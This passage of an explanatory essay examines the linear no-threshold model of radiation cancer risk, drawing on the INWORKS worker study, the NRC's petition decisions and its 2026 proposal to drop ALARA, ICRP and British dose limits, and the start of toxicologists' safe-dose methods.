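Nuclear workers are closer to the case regulators care about. *Cancer mortality after low dose exposure to ionising radiation in workers* (Richardson, Leuraud and colleagues, 2023) reported the latest results of INWORKS, a study of 309,932 workers in France, the UK and the US. The researchers took doses from employer-issued radiation badges, and deaths and their causes from death registers and other records. The average cumulative dose was 17.7 mGy. Of 103,553 deaths, 28,089 were from solid cancers.

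The researchers compared workers of the same country, sex, age and generation, and adjusted for social class and length of employment. They ignored doses from the most recent ten years, since a cancer takes time to develop and kill. They fitted the linear model above and got a slope of 0.52, which means the death rate from solid cancer rose by 52% per gray, or by less than 1% at the average worker's dose.

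To look more closely at low doses, they repeated the calculation with the higher doses left out:

| Cumulative doses included | Rise in solid cancer death rate per Gy | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 52% | 27% to 77% |
| 0 to 200 mGy | 97% | 55% to 139% |
| 0 to 100 mGy | 112% | 45% to 180% |
| 0 to 50 mGy | 138% | 20% to 260% |
| 0 to 20 mGy | 130% | −133% to 406% |

The slope appears steeper at low doses (a supra-linear shape), which is the opposite of what a threshold would produce. But the evidence for a bend is fairly weak. Adding a squared term improved the fit only by an amount that would arise by chance about one time in nine. The bottom row is compatible with a large risk, no risk or a benefit. The 90% intervals also make the results look a little firmer than the more common 95% intervals would. By a rough calculation, a 95% interval would still exclude zero for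 0 to 100 mGy but would just include it for 0 to 50 mGy.

INWORKS has no records of who smoked. If heavier smokers had tended to receive higher doses, lung cancer should account for much of the effect, but the slope was still 46% per gray when lung cancer was excluded. Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, which smoking causes and low-dose radiation is not known to cause, showed little relation to dose. However, the slope was only 20% per gray among workers hired before 1958, with a confidence interval that included zero, and 122% among those hired later. Early badges were less accurate, which may explain some of the gap. Among workers at Mayak, the Soviet plutonium complex, the slope was a quarter to a third of the INWORKS slope. Richardson and colleagues cannot say why, though the early dose records at Mayak are very uncertain.

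INWORKS does not support the common expectation that slow exposure would be much less harmful than sudden exposure. CNSC's *INWORKS*, a summary by Canada's nuclear regulator, compares the workers' 52% per gray with 44% for the bomb survivors in a 2022 analysis. The confidence intervals overlap widely, so slow exposure could still be somewhat safer.

### Why a larger study would not settle it

Brenner and colleagues, citing a 1976 paper by E. E. Pochin and a 1980 paper by Charles Land, use a standard example to show that the sample must grow a hundredfold each time the dose falls tenfold. If researchers need 500 people to measure the effect of 1,000 mSv, they need 50,000 at 100 mSv and about 5 million at 10 mSv.

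The reason is that ordinary cancers vary by chance. Let *N* be the number of people in a study, *p* the share who would die of cancer anyway, and *r* the added risk per unit of dose *d*. Radiation then causes *N* × *r* × *d* extra deaths. The number of ordinary cancer deaths typically varies by about √(*N* × *p* × (1 − *p*)). Dividing the first quantity by the second gives the strength of the signal:

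signal ÷ noise = √*N* × *d* × *r* / √(*p* × (1 − *p*))

If *d* falls to a tenth, √*N* has to rise tenfold to compensate, so *N* has to rise a hundredfold.

About 20% of Americans die of solid cancers. Suppose a million Americans each receive 10 mSv. At a risk of 5% per sievert, the radiation would kill 500 of them, in addition to the roughly 200,000 who would die of solid cancers anyway. But chance alone typically moves the total by 400 in either direction, so a study could not confidently detect the extra 500. With 5 million people, the 2,500 extra deaths would be detectable, because chance variation would be only about 900. At 1 mSv, the yearly US limit for members of the public, a study would need 500 million people to detect the effect as clearly.

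Studying even that many people would remove only the chance variation. An extra 500 deaths on top of 200,000 is an increase of a quarter of 1%, and a very small difference in smoking or diet between the exposed and unexposed groups could hide or produce it. Errors in the records can also affect the result. *Radiation-related occupational cancer and its recognition criteria in South Korea* describes an earlier study of 407,391 nuclear workers in 15 countries that found a significant increase in cancer deaths. The increase was no longer significant when researchers left out the Canadian workers, whose doses were in doubt.

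So a study that finds no effect often proves very little. A slide in Columbia University's *Radiation and Cancer* describes a study of 120,000 nuclear workers with doses of around 40 mSv. The results were consistent with both no risk and the full risk that the bomb survivor data would predict, so supporters of a threshold and supporters of LNT could both cite the study.

The same square rule applies to persuasion, so an experiment needs about a hundred times as many participants to detect a half-point shift as a five-point one. However, persuasion researchers can randomly assign people to talk to a chatbot, which is a large advantage because nobody could ethically assign people to receive a suspected carcinogen.

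### The argument from single tracks

Without data at very low doses, the case for a straight-line relationship between dose and cancer risk depends on physics. Radiation deposits its energy along tracks, the paths of individual particles through tissue. Brenner and colleagues start from the prenatal X-ray studies, which suggest that 10 mGy can cause cancer. At that dose, most cell nuclei in the organ receive one track, or at most a few that are far apart and unlikely to act together. At 1 mGy, a tenth as many tracks pass through the organ and hit about a tenth as many cells. Each of those cells receives the same damage as before, because a track can't be divided into weaker ones. A tenth as many damaged cells should lead to a tenth as many cancers, and risk should keep falling in proportion to dose down to zero.

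The argument is good because it explains why the line should continue at doses too low for anyone to observe the effects. But it assumes that cells respond independently. If damaged cells influence one another, or if the body responds to the overall amount of damage, a hit cell may fare differently at 1 mGy than at 10 mGy. Brenner and colleagues accept this. The interactions that experimenters have seen so far mostly suggest a steeper curve at low doses, because a damaged cell can send signals that harm its undamaged neighbours.

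Persuasion has no basic unit equivalent to a single radiation track, because a weak argument can't be treated as a smaller number of strong ones. No theory of how people change their minds is well enough established to determine the shape of the dose-response curve below the range tested in experiments.

### Calabrese's charge

The toxicologist Edward Calabrese, of the University of Massachusetts Amherst, has argued in many papers since about 2011 that LNT began with misrepresentation. His best-known accusation is against Muller, who had received a manuscript by Ernst Caspari and Curt Stern about a month before his Nobel lecture. Caspari and Stern had exposed flies to radiation slowly over three weeks and found no significant increase in mutations. Muller wrote back that the result was important and that someone should repeat the experiment. He then told his audience in Stockholm that no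 threshold existed and did not mention the experiment.

The members of the 1956 genetics panel separately estimated how much genetic damage a given dose would do, and their answers differed enormously. Calabrese also accuses the panel of leaving out some of the estimates and understating the disagreement to give its advice more authority, and he suggests that an interest in research funding played a part.

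Defenders of the early geneticists, including the physicist Jan Beyea, reply that Calabrese mistakes ordinary scientific judgement for bad faith. The unexposed flies in Caspari's experiment had an unusually high mutation rate, so it was reasonable to want the experiment repeated before giving up a well-supported finding. Follow-up work in Stern's laboratory found something closer to a straight-line relationship between dose and mutations, though Calabrese disputes that work too.

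Muller should probably have mentioned the experiment. Admitting one contrary result would have made his lecture more accurate and hardly less persuasive. But even if Calabrese is right about everything, Muller's conduct had no effect on the cancers that developed among the children in the prenatal studies and the workers in INWORKS. The history does affect trust in expert panels, which regulators rely on heavily. If a panel once concealed disagreement among its members, that is a reason to ask later panels to publish theirs.

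### Repair, spacing and benefit

The scientific objections are more serious. Human cells constantly repair damage to their DNA. Supporters of the petitions that the Commission rejected in 2021 argued that cell division alone causes far more double-strand breaks, in which both strands of the DNA snap, than natural radiation does. They reasoned that if the body copes with those breaks, it can cope with slightly more.

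A real threshold, though, requires perfect repair. If cells correctly mend 999 of every 1,000 breaks at any dose, the risk is a thousandth of what it would be without repair, but it is still proportional to dose. The US National Cancer Institute told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that the repair of double-strand breaks is prone to errors. The Environmental Protection Agency added that a single radiation track can cause complex damage of a kind only radiation produces. Critics have a stronger argument when they say that repair gets worse as damage accumulates, so that a cell with one break mends it more reliably than a cell with fifty. Risk at low doses would then be closer to zero than a proportional relationship predicts, but it would not reach zero without perfect repair.

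A related objection is that radiation does less harm when the dose is spread over time. In Works in Progress' *How to lie about radiation* (2026), Alex Chalmers and Ben Southwood compare radiation to alcohol. They argue that a beer every night for a year does much less harm than 365 beers at once, yet regulation treats the yearly total as what matters. Halving the risk estimate for slow exposure answers only a small part of this objection, since the nightly beers are much less than half as dangerous as the binge. But the analogy fits poorly with INWORKS, whose workers received their radiation a little at a time over many years and had a risk per gray no lower than the bomb survivors'.

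Some critics go further and argue that low doses are beneficial, an effect called hormesis, on the theory that a little damage stimulates repair or the immune system. Experiments do show that a small dose can make cells more resistant to a larger one, but the protection lasts only between 4 and 48 hours. Animal results conflict. Brenner and colleagues cite one experiment in which 138 mice given 500 mGy lived 50 days longer than unexposed mice, and another in which 1,390 mice of a different strain lived 75 days less after the same dose. In the studies where animals lived longer, the main reason was fewer deaths from infections and other diseases, and cancer rates were not generally lower.

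The human evidence for a benefit is weaker. *Overview of Biological, Epidemiological, and Clinical Evidence of Radiation Hormesis* describes a study that found unusually few cancer deaths in Misasa, a Japanese spa town whose air contains a lot of radon, a radioactive gas. Six years later, another study divided residents by the radon level in their homes and found no difference between the groups. Several studies have found less cancer in regions with high natural radiation, but these regions tend to be at high altitude, where the air is cleaner.

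### Two reviews with different conclusions

In 2005 the French Academy of Sciences and National Academy of Medicine jointly expressed "doubts on the validity of using LNT" to estimate cancer risk at low doses. They placed much more weight than other bodies on the cell's defenses, including the death of damaged cells before they can turn cancerous, and held that these defenses work differently at low doses. They particularly criticized multiplying a tiny risk by a huge population to produce a death toll. But they accepted LNT as a useful practical tool for setting rules above 10 mSv.

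A year later, a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences published BEIR VII, the seventh report in a series on the biological effects of ionizing radiation. With much the same literature available, the committee found "no compelling evidence" of a dose below which the risk of tumours is zero, and concluded that the data were consistent with a linear relationship between dose and risk. It judged that most experiments did not support hormesis, the idea that low doses are beneficial.

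"Consistent with" is a weak claim, since data this uncertain are consistent with several dose-response curves. The two bodies disagreed mainly about what to believe at doses where the epidemiology is inconclusive. The French gave priority to cells' ability to protect themselves, while the Americans gave priority to the lack of evidence that this protection is complete. INWORKS has since strengthened the American position for doses of 50 to 100 mGy, but it provides little evidence about the effects of 5 mGy.

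### The petitions of 2015

In February 2015 Carol Marcus, Mark Miller, and a group led by Mohan Doss petitioned the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to stop using the linear no-threshold model. They wanted to raise the annual dose limit from 50 to 100 mSv for workers and from 1 to 100 mSv for the public. They also asked the Commission to abolish the duty to keep doses as low as reasonably achievable and the lower limits for children and pregnant women. "Why deprive the public of the benefits of low dose radiation?" Marcus asked. Of 635 distinct comments on the petitions, 535 opposed them.

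The Commission denied the petitions in August 2021. On the science, it relied on BEIR VII, other expert reviews, and comments from three federal agencies. The National Cancer Institute said that the petitioners had cited studies selectively, including some old results that later follow-up of the same people had overturned. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health saw nothing new in the petitions and pointed to an early INWORKS finding on leukaemia. Supporters of the petitions had mentioned parts of India and Brazil where natural radiation is high but cancer rates are not. The Commission replied that failing to observe an effect does not show that the effect is absent.

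But the Commission's decision did not depend on LNT being true. It conceded that the risk at low doses is uncertain, and said that it uses the model as a basis for rules, not to assess that risk. Its own medical advisers had said it was unsettled which dose-response curve is correct, and still recommended keeping the linear model. This reasoning was enough to defeat the petitions, which asked for a hundredfold increase in the public limit based on a disputed benefit. A more modest petition, such as one to ignore doses below 1 mSv, would have been harder to answer.

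*Reevaluation of Radiation Protection Standards for Workers and the Public* (Wagner, Kanter and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the evidence for Idaho National Laboratory, a US government laboratory. According to Nuclear News' *INL makes a case for eliminating ALARA and setting higher dose limits* (2025), the review concluded that studies have "consistently failed" to show significant effects below 100 mSv at low dose rates. This conclusion is difficult to reconcile with the INWORKS result for 0 to 100 mGy. The review did not recommend abandoning LNT, and Devanney objects to this in *annual radiation limits are biological*.

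In 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission reconsidered LNT under a presidential order that had called the model unsound. *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC's Radiation Protection Framework*, a proposed rule, nevertheless keeps the model. The Commission found no alternative ready for use in regulation, and it cited a 2020 analysis suggesting that any threshold for cancer would be no higher than 10 mSv. Political pressure gave the Commission good reason to look hard for a threshold, so its failure to find one is some evidence against there being one.

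### A true line or a prudent one

People who argue about LNT are often arguing about two different claims. One is that risk is proportional to dose even at low doses, so that 10 mSv carries a hundredth of the risk of 1,000 mSv (or a two-hundredth, with the correction for slow exposure). The other is that regulators should act as if this were true. In 2017 John Boice, then president of the US National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements, rejected the first claim and accepted the second. He considered LNT the wrong tool for estimating risk but the best one available for protecting people.

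Together, the survivor studies, INWORKS, the single-track argument and the work on DNA repair make a threshold above 100 mSv very unlikely and a threshold of around 50 mSv doubtful. They provide little evidence about doses below about 10 mSv. The International Atomic Energy Agency bases its standards on the linear no-threshold model (LNT) while calling it "probably not provable" at low doses.

Whether LNT is a prudent default depends partly on the same evidence and partly on the consequences of being wrong. Regulators who assume LNT when there is a threshold waste money and may frighten people away from useful scans or into harmful evacuations. If they assume a threshold when LNT is correct, people die of cancers that nobody can trace to radiation. The Commission dismissed the worry about scans because their use had grown rapidly while LNT was in force. LNT did not stop that growth, but it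 may still have put off some patients.

Caution also doesn't require certainty that LNT is right, because doubt about the model reduces the expected harm without eliminating it. Suppose a regulator thinks there is only a one-in-five chance that LNT is right, and that otherwise 10 mSv is harmless. If a million people each receive that dose, LNT predicts 500 deaths, so the regulator should expect 100. A regulator who thought the dose might be beneficial would have to subtract the expected benefit, so the evidence on hormesis matters even to people who only want a sensible default.

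A linear model is also convenient to administer. If risk is proportional to dose, a power station's operator can work out the risk the station adds without knowing what else its neighbours have been exposed to. If there is a threshold, the same extra dose might be harmless to one neighbour and dangerous to another who has just had several CT scans.

A straight line is not the most cautious choice, however, since INWORKS found a steeper slope at low doses. Regulators also cannot entirely separate using LNT to set rules from using it to estimate actual risk, because they need a number to say how much protection a rule provides, and LNT is the default model for calculating it. The Commission said in 2021 that it did not use LNT to assess actual risk, but its 2026 proposal used a linear calculation to estimate that 1 mSv a year would raise a person's lifetime risk of dying of cancer from 20%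 to 20.35%, according to *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?* (Pappas, 2026).

The default model also tends to prevail. The Commission has kept LNT because it has seen no convincing evidence of a threshold, but nobody is likely to produce such evidence at very low doses, where studies would need extremely large samples. If the Commission had started from a threshold of 10 mSv and required convincing evidence of harm below it, it would probably have kept that threshold for the same reason.

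Breakthrough Journal's *How to Regulate Radiation Exposure* calls LNT trans-scientific, the physicist Alvin Weinberg's word for questions that people can ask of science but science cannot answer. It argues that replacing the model would take decades and would not settle the policy dispute. A regulator certain that a dose of 10 mSv kills one person in 2,000 would still have to decide whether to allow it.

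## How radiation limits are set when no dose is assumed safe

Virtually all national radiation regulations follow the advice of the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an independent charity founded in 1928 that has no legal power. For doses below about 100 mSv, the ICRP uses the linear no-threshold (LNT) model, which assumes that any dose adds some risk, and calls it a prudent basis for managing small exposures. Since this leaves no safe dose to set as a limit, the ICRP says regulators should justify the activity, reduce the doses, and cap what any one person receives.

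### Justify, reduce, cap

Justification means a decision to expose people to radiation must do more good than harm. A power station or a cancer clinic can pass this test, but the ICRP thinks adding radioactive material to toys or jewellery can't, however small the dose. This judgement comes before any dose is measured, and in practice legislatures and licensing authorities make it.

The duty to reduce doses is known as ALARA, which the ICRP now calls optimisation. Operators must keep the likelihood of exposure, the size of the doses, and the number of people exposed as low as reasonably achievable, taking economic and social factors into account. The ICRP's 1959 wording was "as low as practicable", and the later change to "reasonably achievable" put more weight on cost.

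The dose limit caps one person's total dose from all regulated sources, excluding natural radiation and the doses patients receive for their own treatment. It is necessary because the cheapest way to reduce the population's combined dose may be to give a few people a great deal of it. The ICRP also recommends constraints, which are lower ceilings for a single source, because a person may live near two power stations that each keep within the limit but together could exceed it.

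An operator that keeps everyone under the cap has met only one of the three requirements. It must also halve a dose that is already legal if it can do so cheaply.

### What the caps imply

The ICRP recommends a limit of 1 mSv a year for members of the public. For workers it recommends an average of 20 mSv a year over five years, with no more than 50 mSv in any single year. The United States has the same public limit but allows workers 50 mSv every year.

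The risk from each of these doses is the dose multiplied by the ICRP's risk coefficient. Harrison (2023) gives the current value as 5.7% per sievert for a whole population. The value for working-age adults is lower, at 4.2%, mainly because children are more sensitive to radiation. Both differ slightly from the 5% per sievert for fatal cancer in the previous section because the ICRP counts "detriment", which also gives some weight to non-fatal cancers and inherited disease.

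| Limit | Risk from one year at the limit | Risk from many years at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Public, 1 mSv a year | 1 in 17,500 | 1 in 250 over 70 years |
| Workers, 20 mSv a year (ICRP) | 1 in 1,200 | 1 in 30 over 40 years |
| Workers, 50 mSv a year (US) | 1 in 480 | 1 in 12 over 40 years |

Nobody would call a 1 in 12 chance of serious harm safe, but hardly anyone receives the limit every year. The average nuclear worker in INWORKS had received 17.7 mGy over an entire career, which is less than the ICRP allows in a year. Most of the protection comes from keeping doses well under the limit, which ALARA requires.

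The radiation limit for adult workers is 20 or 50 times as high as the limit for the public. Workers are allowed more risk because they have agreed to the job, they are paid for it, and their employers measure their doses. They are also somewhat less sensitive to radiation than the public as a whole, but that difference is too small to explain the gap between the limits.

Setting the worker limit also took considerable judgement. In 1977 the ICRP compared radiation work with other occupations known for good safety standards, in which no more than about one worker in 10,000 died on the job each year. It estimated that an average dose of 5 mSv a year would carry a slightly smaller risk. Experience suggested that workers received on average no more than a tenth of the limit, so the ICRP recommended a limit of 50 mSv a year. That choice depended on the expectation that most workers would stay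 far below the limit.

By 1990 new data on the bomb survivors had increased the estimated risk, and the ICRP lowered the worker limit to 20 mSv a year. It had previously based the limit on the death rate in safe industries. This time it considered annual doses of 10, 20, 30 and 50 mSv and chose the one whose consequences it judged just short of unacceptable. On the new estimates, a career at 20 mSv a year was more dangerous than a career at 50 mSv had appeared in 1977, so the lower limit tolerated a higher estimated risk. US regulators considered the lower limit but declined to adopt it, citing their own experience.

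Some radiation limits do aim at a safe dose. Skin burns occur only when radiation kills many cells, so regulators can find the threshold dose and set the limit below it. But the ICRP defines the threshold as the dose that produces the injury in 1% of people, and thresholds can turn out to be wrong. The ICRP has lowered its threshold for cataracts to about 500 mGy, and some research suggests that cataracts may have no threshold. The ICRP gives a similar threshold for heart disease and stroke. A worker who received 20 mSv a year would pass it after 25 years.

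### A price for each unit of dose

"Reasonably achievable" is too vague to settle whether a plant should buy a particular piece of shielding, so the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) puts a price on radiation dose. The price is set per person-rem, which is one rem (10 mSv) to one person, or a tenth of a rem to each of ten people.

In 1995 the NRC valued each person-rem avoided at $2,000. It took $3 million as the value of a statistical life, which is what people are willing to pay for small reductions in risk that add up to one death prevented. It multiplied this by a risk of 7.3 in 10,000 per person-rem and rounded the result. In the Federal Register (2022), the NRC announced the current figure of $5,200 per person-rem in 2014 dollars, or $520 per person-millisievert, the unit used here. The value of a statistical life had risen to $9 million, while the estimated risk had fallen to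 roughly 5.8 in 10,000.

Suppose 20 people work in a room where each receives 5 mSv a year. A shield that costs $150,000 would last ten years and reduce each person's dose by 2 mSv a year. It would avoid:

20 people × 2 mSv × 10 years = 400 person-mSv

At $520 per person-mSv, the 400 person-mSv that the shield averts are worth $208,000, so the plant should buy it. This calculation ignores discounting, which would make later dose reductions worth less. A thicker shield would cost another $150,000 and lower each worker's dose by another 0.5 mSv a year. The extra 100 person-mSv averted are worth only $52,000, so the plant can use the thinner shield, even though its workers still receive 3 mSv a year and the NRC assumes that this dose does some harm.

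The $208,000 figure depends on LNT, so any doubt about LNT applies to it too. If there is a threshold at 10 mSv, the shield may be worth nothing, and if the steeper slope that INWORKS found at low doses is real, the shield is worth more than that figure.

### Britain's three bands

Britain sorts risks into bands and expects a different level of effort to reduce them in each. A Royal Society study group proposed something similar in 1983. It thought a 1 in 100 chance of death each year was plainly unacceptable, but that 1 in 1,000 was hardly totally unacceptable if the person knew about the risk, got something in return, and understood that everything reasonable had been done to reduce it. It noted that few people would spend their own money to reduce a yearly risk of 1 in 100,000.

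The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, developed the idea for nuclear power stations and later applied it to industry generally. The table shows its risk boundaries and the yearly radiation dose that would produce each risk, calculated from the ICRP's coefficients. The doses are approximate because the coefficients cover more than deaths.

| Band | Yearly risk of death | Dose for the public | Dose for workers |
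|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 10,000 (public) or 1 in 1,000 (workers) | Above 1.8 mSv | Above 24 mSv |
| Tolerable | In between | 0.02 to 1.8 mSv | 0.02 to 24 mSv |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Below 0.02 mSv | Below 0.02 mSv |

Regulators will not normally allow a risk in the top band, whatever its benefits. In the middle band, the operator must reduce the risk until any further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. In the lowest band, regulators rarely require further reductions. The ICRP's limits fall towards the top of the middle band, while a worker who receives the US maximum of 50 mSv is well inside the top band.

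The word "grossly" means that a British operator must spend more than the benefit is worth before it may stop, whereas the American price weighs cost and benefit equally. The Health and Safety Executive has not fixed how much more. If it were three times the benefit, the thicker shield would count as worth $156,000, and the plant would have to buy it.

Natural radiation, at about 3 mSv a year, would be unacceptable under the British standard if a company were responsible for it. This is why critics find limits below the natural level absurd. The standard is consistent, though, because its bands are for risks that someone imposes and could reduce.

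### Adding up tiny doses

Collective dose is the sum of everyone's individual doses, measured in person-sieverts. The person-points used earlier for persuasion are the same kind of quantity. Under LNT, this total alone determines the expected harm. If 1,000 workers each receive 100 mSv, the collective dose is 100 person-sieverts. The total is the same if a million passengers each receive 0.1 mSv flying from New York to London and back. At a risk of 5% per sievert, there would be five expected deaths in either group.

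The ICRP accepts collective dose as a tool for choosing between ways of protecting people, such as two maintenance plans at a power station. But its 2007 recommendations warned against using it to predict deaths from trivial doses to large populations. Studies have found extra cancers at around 100 mSv, which gives some support to the estimate of five deaths among the workers. No study could detect the five deaths estimated among the passengers, and the true number could be zero. Such estimates become even less certain when analysts add up doses across the world and over thousands of years, because they must also guess how many people will be alive and how well medicine will treat cancer.

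It is a little awkward to use this calculation to decide whether to buy a shield but not to report deaths. The price of $5,200 per person-rem and the figure of five deaths both come from multiplying a small risk by a sum of doses. If the result is good enough to justify buying a shield, it's hard to see why it isn't good enough to report. The best defence is that someone choosing between shields needs an average over what might be true, and the linear no-threshold (LNT) model supplies a cautious one. People who read in a newspaper that there were five deaths will think that someone has counted them.

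That is a good reason to publish such estimates with their uncertainty and to say how much of the total comes from very small doses, but it isn't a reason to treat the harm as zero.

### The floor that Congress removed

If every dose adds some risk, a regulator could spend its time on doses too small for anyone to care about. The obvious remedy is to set a level below which the rules no longer apply. In 1985 Congress told the NRC to consider exempting some radioactive waste from control, and the following year the NRC said it would consider doing so if nobody was likely to receive more than a few millirem a year (a few hundredths of a millisievert).

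The NRC's *Below Regulatory Concern; Policy Statement* (1990) extended the idea to more kinds of activity. The NRC could exempt an activity if it gave no one more than 0.1 mSv a year, or 0.01 mSv if it would expose many people, for instance through a consumer product. The collective dose also had to be below 10 person-sieverts a year. At today's ICRP coefficient, 0.1 mSv carries a risk of about 1 in 175,000, and 0.01 mSv carries a risk of less than 1 in a million, which British regulators would call broadly acceptable.

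Within days, George Mitchell, the Senate majority leader, called the policy unsound and objected that it would let the NRC override states that wanted to protect their residents better. Environmental groups also opposed it, including the Natural Resources Defense Council, whose scientist Thomas Cochran made the case against it in *Definitely Not Below Regulatory Concern*. The NRC suspended the policy in 1991. Congress revoked the 1986 and 1990 statements in the Energy Policy Act of 1992, and the NRC (1993) formally withdrew them the following August.

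The NRC's numbers were defensible, but its own statements made them hard to defend. It had told the public for decades that it assumed every dose carried some risk. Under that assumption, an exempt activity at the collective limit would cause about one death every two years, and the policy allowed the NRC to exempt many activities. Calling those deaths "below regulatory concern" sounded indifferent. The NRC could have truthfully said that it was choosing to tolerate a very small risk because its inspectors had more important things to do.

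Floors have survived where they attracted less attention. The International Atomic Energy Agency's safety standards let governments exempt sources that give people no more than about 0.01 mSv a year, which is the lower of the two American figures. So a floor is compatible with LNT if people accept it as a choice.

### The order to reconsider

On 23 May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to rewrite its regulations, as part of a plan to quadruple American nuclear capacity by 2050. The order, as quoted by AIP, said that the linear no-threshold (LNT) model and the "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA) principle "lack sound scientific basis and produce irrational results". It gave the example of nuclear plants having to protect people against radiation below natural levels. It told the NRC to reconsider both and to specifically consider "determinate" limits,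 meaning fixed numerical limits with no duty to reduce exposure further below them.

The complaint about natural levels is weaker than it sounds, because the natural level has no special status under LNT. It is still somewhat useful as a guide to what people tolerate, since few people ask about natural radiation before moving to a new city, even when the move adds a millisievert a year to their dose.

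McDermott (2026) reports in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation* that the Energy Department, which runs its own nuclear sites, has already stopped using ALARA. The NRC, which regulates civilian nuclear power and radioactive materials, published a proposed rule in July 2026.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission rejected the central request. It reasoned that a fixed limit, with no requirement to reduce doses further, makes sense for skin burns because the limit can be set below a known threshold. It had found no such threshold for cancer, so it kept the linear model and the basic dose limits and instead proposed removing ALARA, the requirement to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable".

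### Actions graded by dose

The NRC would replace ALARA with a series of trigger levels, requiring more protection as doses pass each one. The agency is still working out the details, but Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026) lists the agency's examples. An expected dose of 1 mSv a year might require radiation training, and 5 mSv might require a personal dose monitor. At 50 mSv, the employer would need to use a new extension, which would let a worker receive up to 100 mSv in one year if the five-year average stays below the annual limit.

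The NRC would also relax several rules that protect the public. Operators would not have to analyse expected public doses below 0.25 mSv a year, and could weigh the cost of reducing doses above that level. The ceiling for radioactive releases into air and water would rise from 0.1 to 0.25 mSv a year. The NRC estimates that a person who received the maximum for 70 years would have a 0.09% risk of a fatal cancer from that exposure, up from 0.04% at the current ceiling. An operator could ask for a ceiling of up to 1 mSv if it showed that reducing its releases was not worth the cost.

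The new level for public doses is higher than the floor Congress removed in 1992, but these plants would still need a licence, whereas the old policy would have released an activity from control. At a public meeting that ASNT (2026) covered, NRC staff member David Garmon said operators would still have to monitor and record their releases "down to zero", and that 0.25 mSv was only the level for reporting them.

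The NRC's main argument is that, in practice, ALARA no longer limits how far operators are expected to reduce doses. When it rejected the petitions against LNT in 2021, the NRC said that operators had to take only reasonable measures and did not have to reach the lowest possible dose. It still considers that reading correct, but now says that operators and inspectors came to expect any available reduction, however small. The amount operators will pay to avoid a person-rem varies widely and is generally far more than $5,200. Inspectors could also enforce such a vague duty inconsistently. The NRC considered explaining again what "reasonable" means, but concluded that this would have no lasting effect.

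That evidence shows that many plants spend more than the official price, which a plant can have its own reasons to do, such as good relations with its workers. It also suggests a milder remedy, since the NRC could have kept the duty and removed most of the ambiguity by making $5,200 the binding point at which an operator may stop.

The graded system leaves a gap that the price did not, an example of the bumpiness that Kolber describes. Suppose 100 workers each receive 4 mSv a year, and $10,000 of shielding would halve that. In the first year alone, the shielding would avoid 200 person-mSv, worth $104,000, so under ALARA the plant should buy it. Under the example levels, the workers are above the trigger for training but below the one for monitors, and the plant could legally leave their doses as they are.

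The proposal also changes the role of the dose limits. The NRC defines the graded approach as a way to make sure that doses don't exceed the limits, and says that complying with the limits is enough protection. The ICRP set its limits at the highest doses it considered tolerable, and expected operators to stay well below them. Without the duty to reduce doses further, operators would only have to meet the limits.

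### What the critics say

The NRC (2026) defended the change by saying that its limits are "well below levels associated with known health effects". This is doubtful for workers. Someone who receives the maximum of 50 mSv a year reaches 100 mSv in two years, and INWORKS found more cancer deaths among workers with total doses of 100 mSv or less. The claim is easier to defend for the public, although 1 mSv a year adds up to 70 mSv over a lifetime.

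Amir Bahadori, a health physicist at Kansas State University, told Nuclear News that the proposal was generally consistent with the science but did not acknowledge key studies that support LNT. He called the expected savings "quite small". The NRC estimates them at $9.53 million a year for industry and just under $1 million for state and federal regulators. He said workers might ask for higher pay if their doses rose even slightly, which could cancel out the savings. He also thought the very low limits on releases had helped the industry by making it easy to rebut claims that power plants harm their neighbours.

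The NRC values each person-rem at $5,200, so the savings it has counted, about $10.5 million a year, are equivalent to some 2,000 person-rem a year, or an extra 1 mSv for each of 20,000 people. If the rule raised total doses by more than that, the harm would outweigh those savings. The NRC expects no such increase, because existing programmes already comply and operators may keep them. Its estimate also leaves out benefits it couldn't quantify, and its chairman, Ho Nieh, expects the rule to mainly affect companies that design new, smaller reactors.

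Nicole Martinez, a health physicist at Clemson University and a member of the ICRP, likes the idea of a graded approach but objects to the details. She would give workers a personal monitor at 1 mSv a year, not 5. She doesn't see how the NRC can let people exceed the annual limit without counting their lifetime dose, which the agency considers impractical to track. Five years at the US limit add up to 250 mSv, while the ICRP allows 100 mSv over the same period. She also worries that employers might reward workers for accepting higher doses. She suspects that some of the replacements for ALARA, which has been criticized as subjective, are "just a different type of subjectivity"; starting monitoring at 5 mSv, for example, is still a judgment.

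Participants at the public meeting complained that 45 days was too short to comment on changes of this size, but the NRC refused to extend the period, which ended on 31 August. The President's order had set a deadline of 23 November 2026 for all the new rules, and in March the agency said it would meet it, according to Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026). Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) shows that by September the planned date for this rule had moved to 17 February 2027. The NRC had still not issued a final rule in early December, so ALARA remains a legal duty for the plants, hospitals and laboratories it regulates.

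## How toxicologists calculate safe doses of chemicals

Toxicologists usually have no human data comparable to the studies of atomic bomb survivors that radiation regulators could use. They rely instead on a few hundred rats or mice fed a chemical every day at doses far above those in human food or water. They then use one of two standard methods to calculate a permitted dose for people. If they think small doses are harmless, they divide a dose from the experiment by a safety margin. If they think every dose carries some risk, they draw a straight line from the experimental results down to zero, as in the LNT model for radiation. The two methods can produce limits a thousandfold apart from the same experiment.

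### Dividing by a hundred

Suppose researchers feed groups of rats 0, 3, 10, 30 or 100 mg of a chemical per kilogram of body weight each day. Liver damage is clearly more common at 30 and 100 mg/kg than in the untreated rats, but not at 3 or 10 mg/kg. The no-observed-adverse-effect level is then 10 mg/kg a day, the highest tested dose at which the researchers saw no increase in harm.

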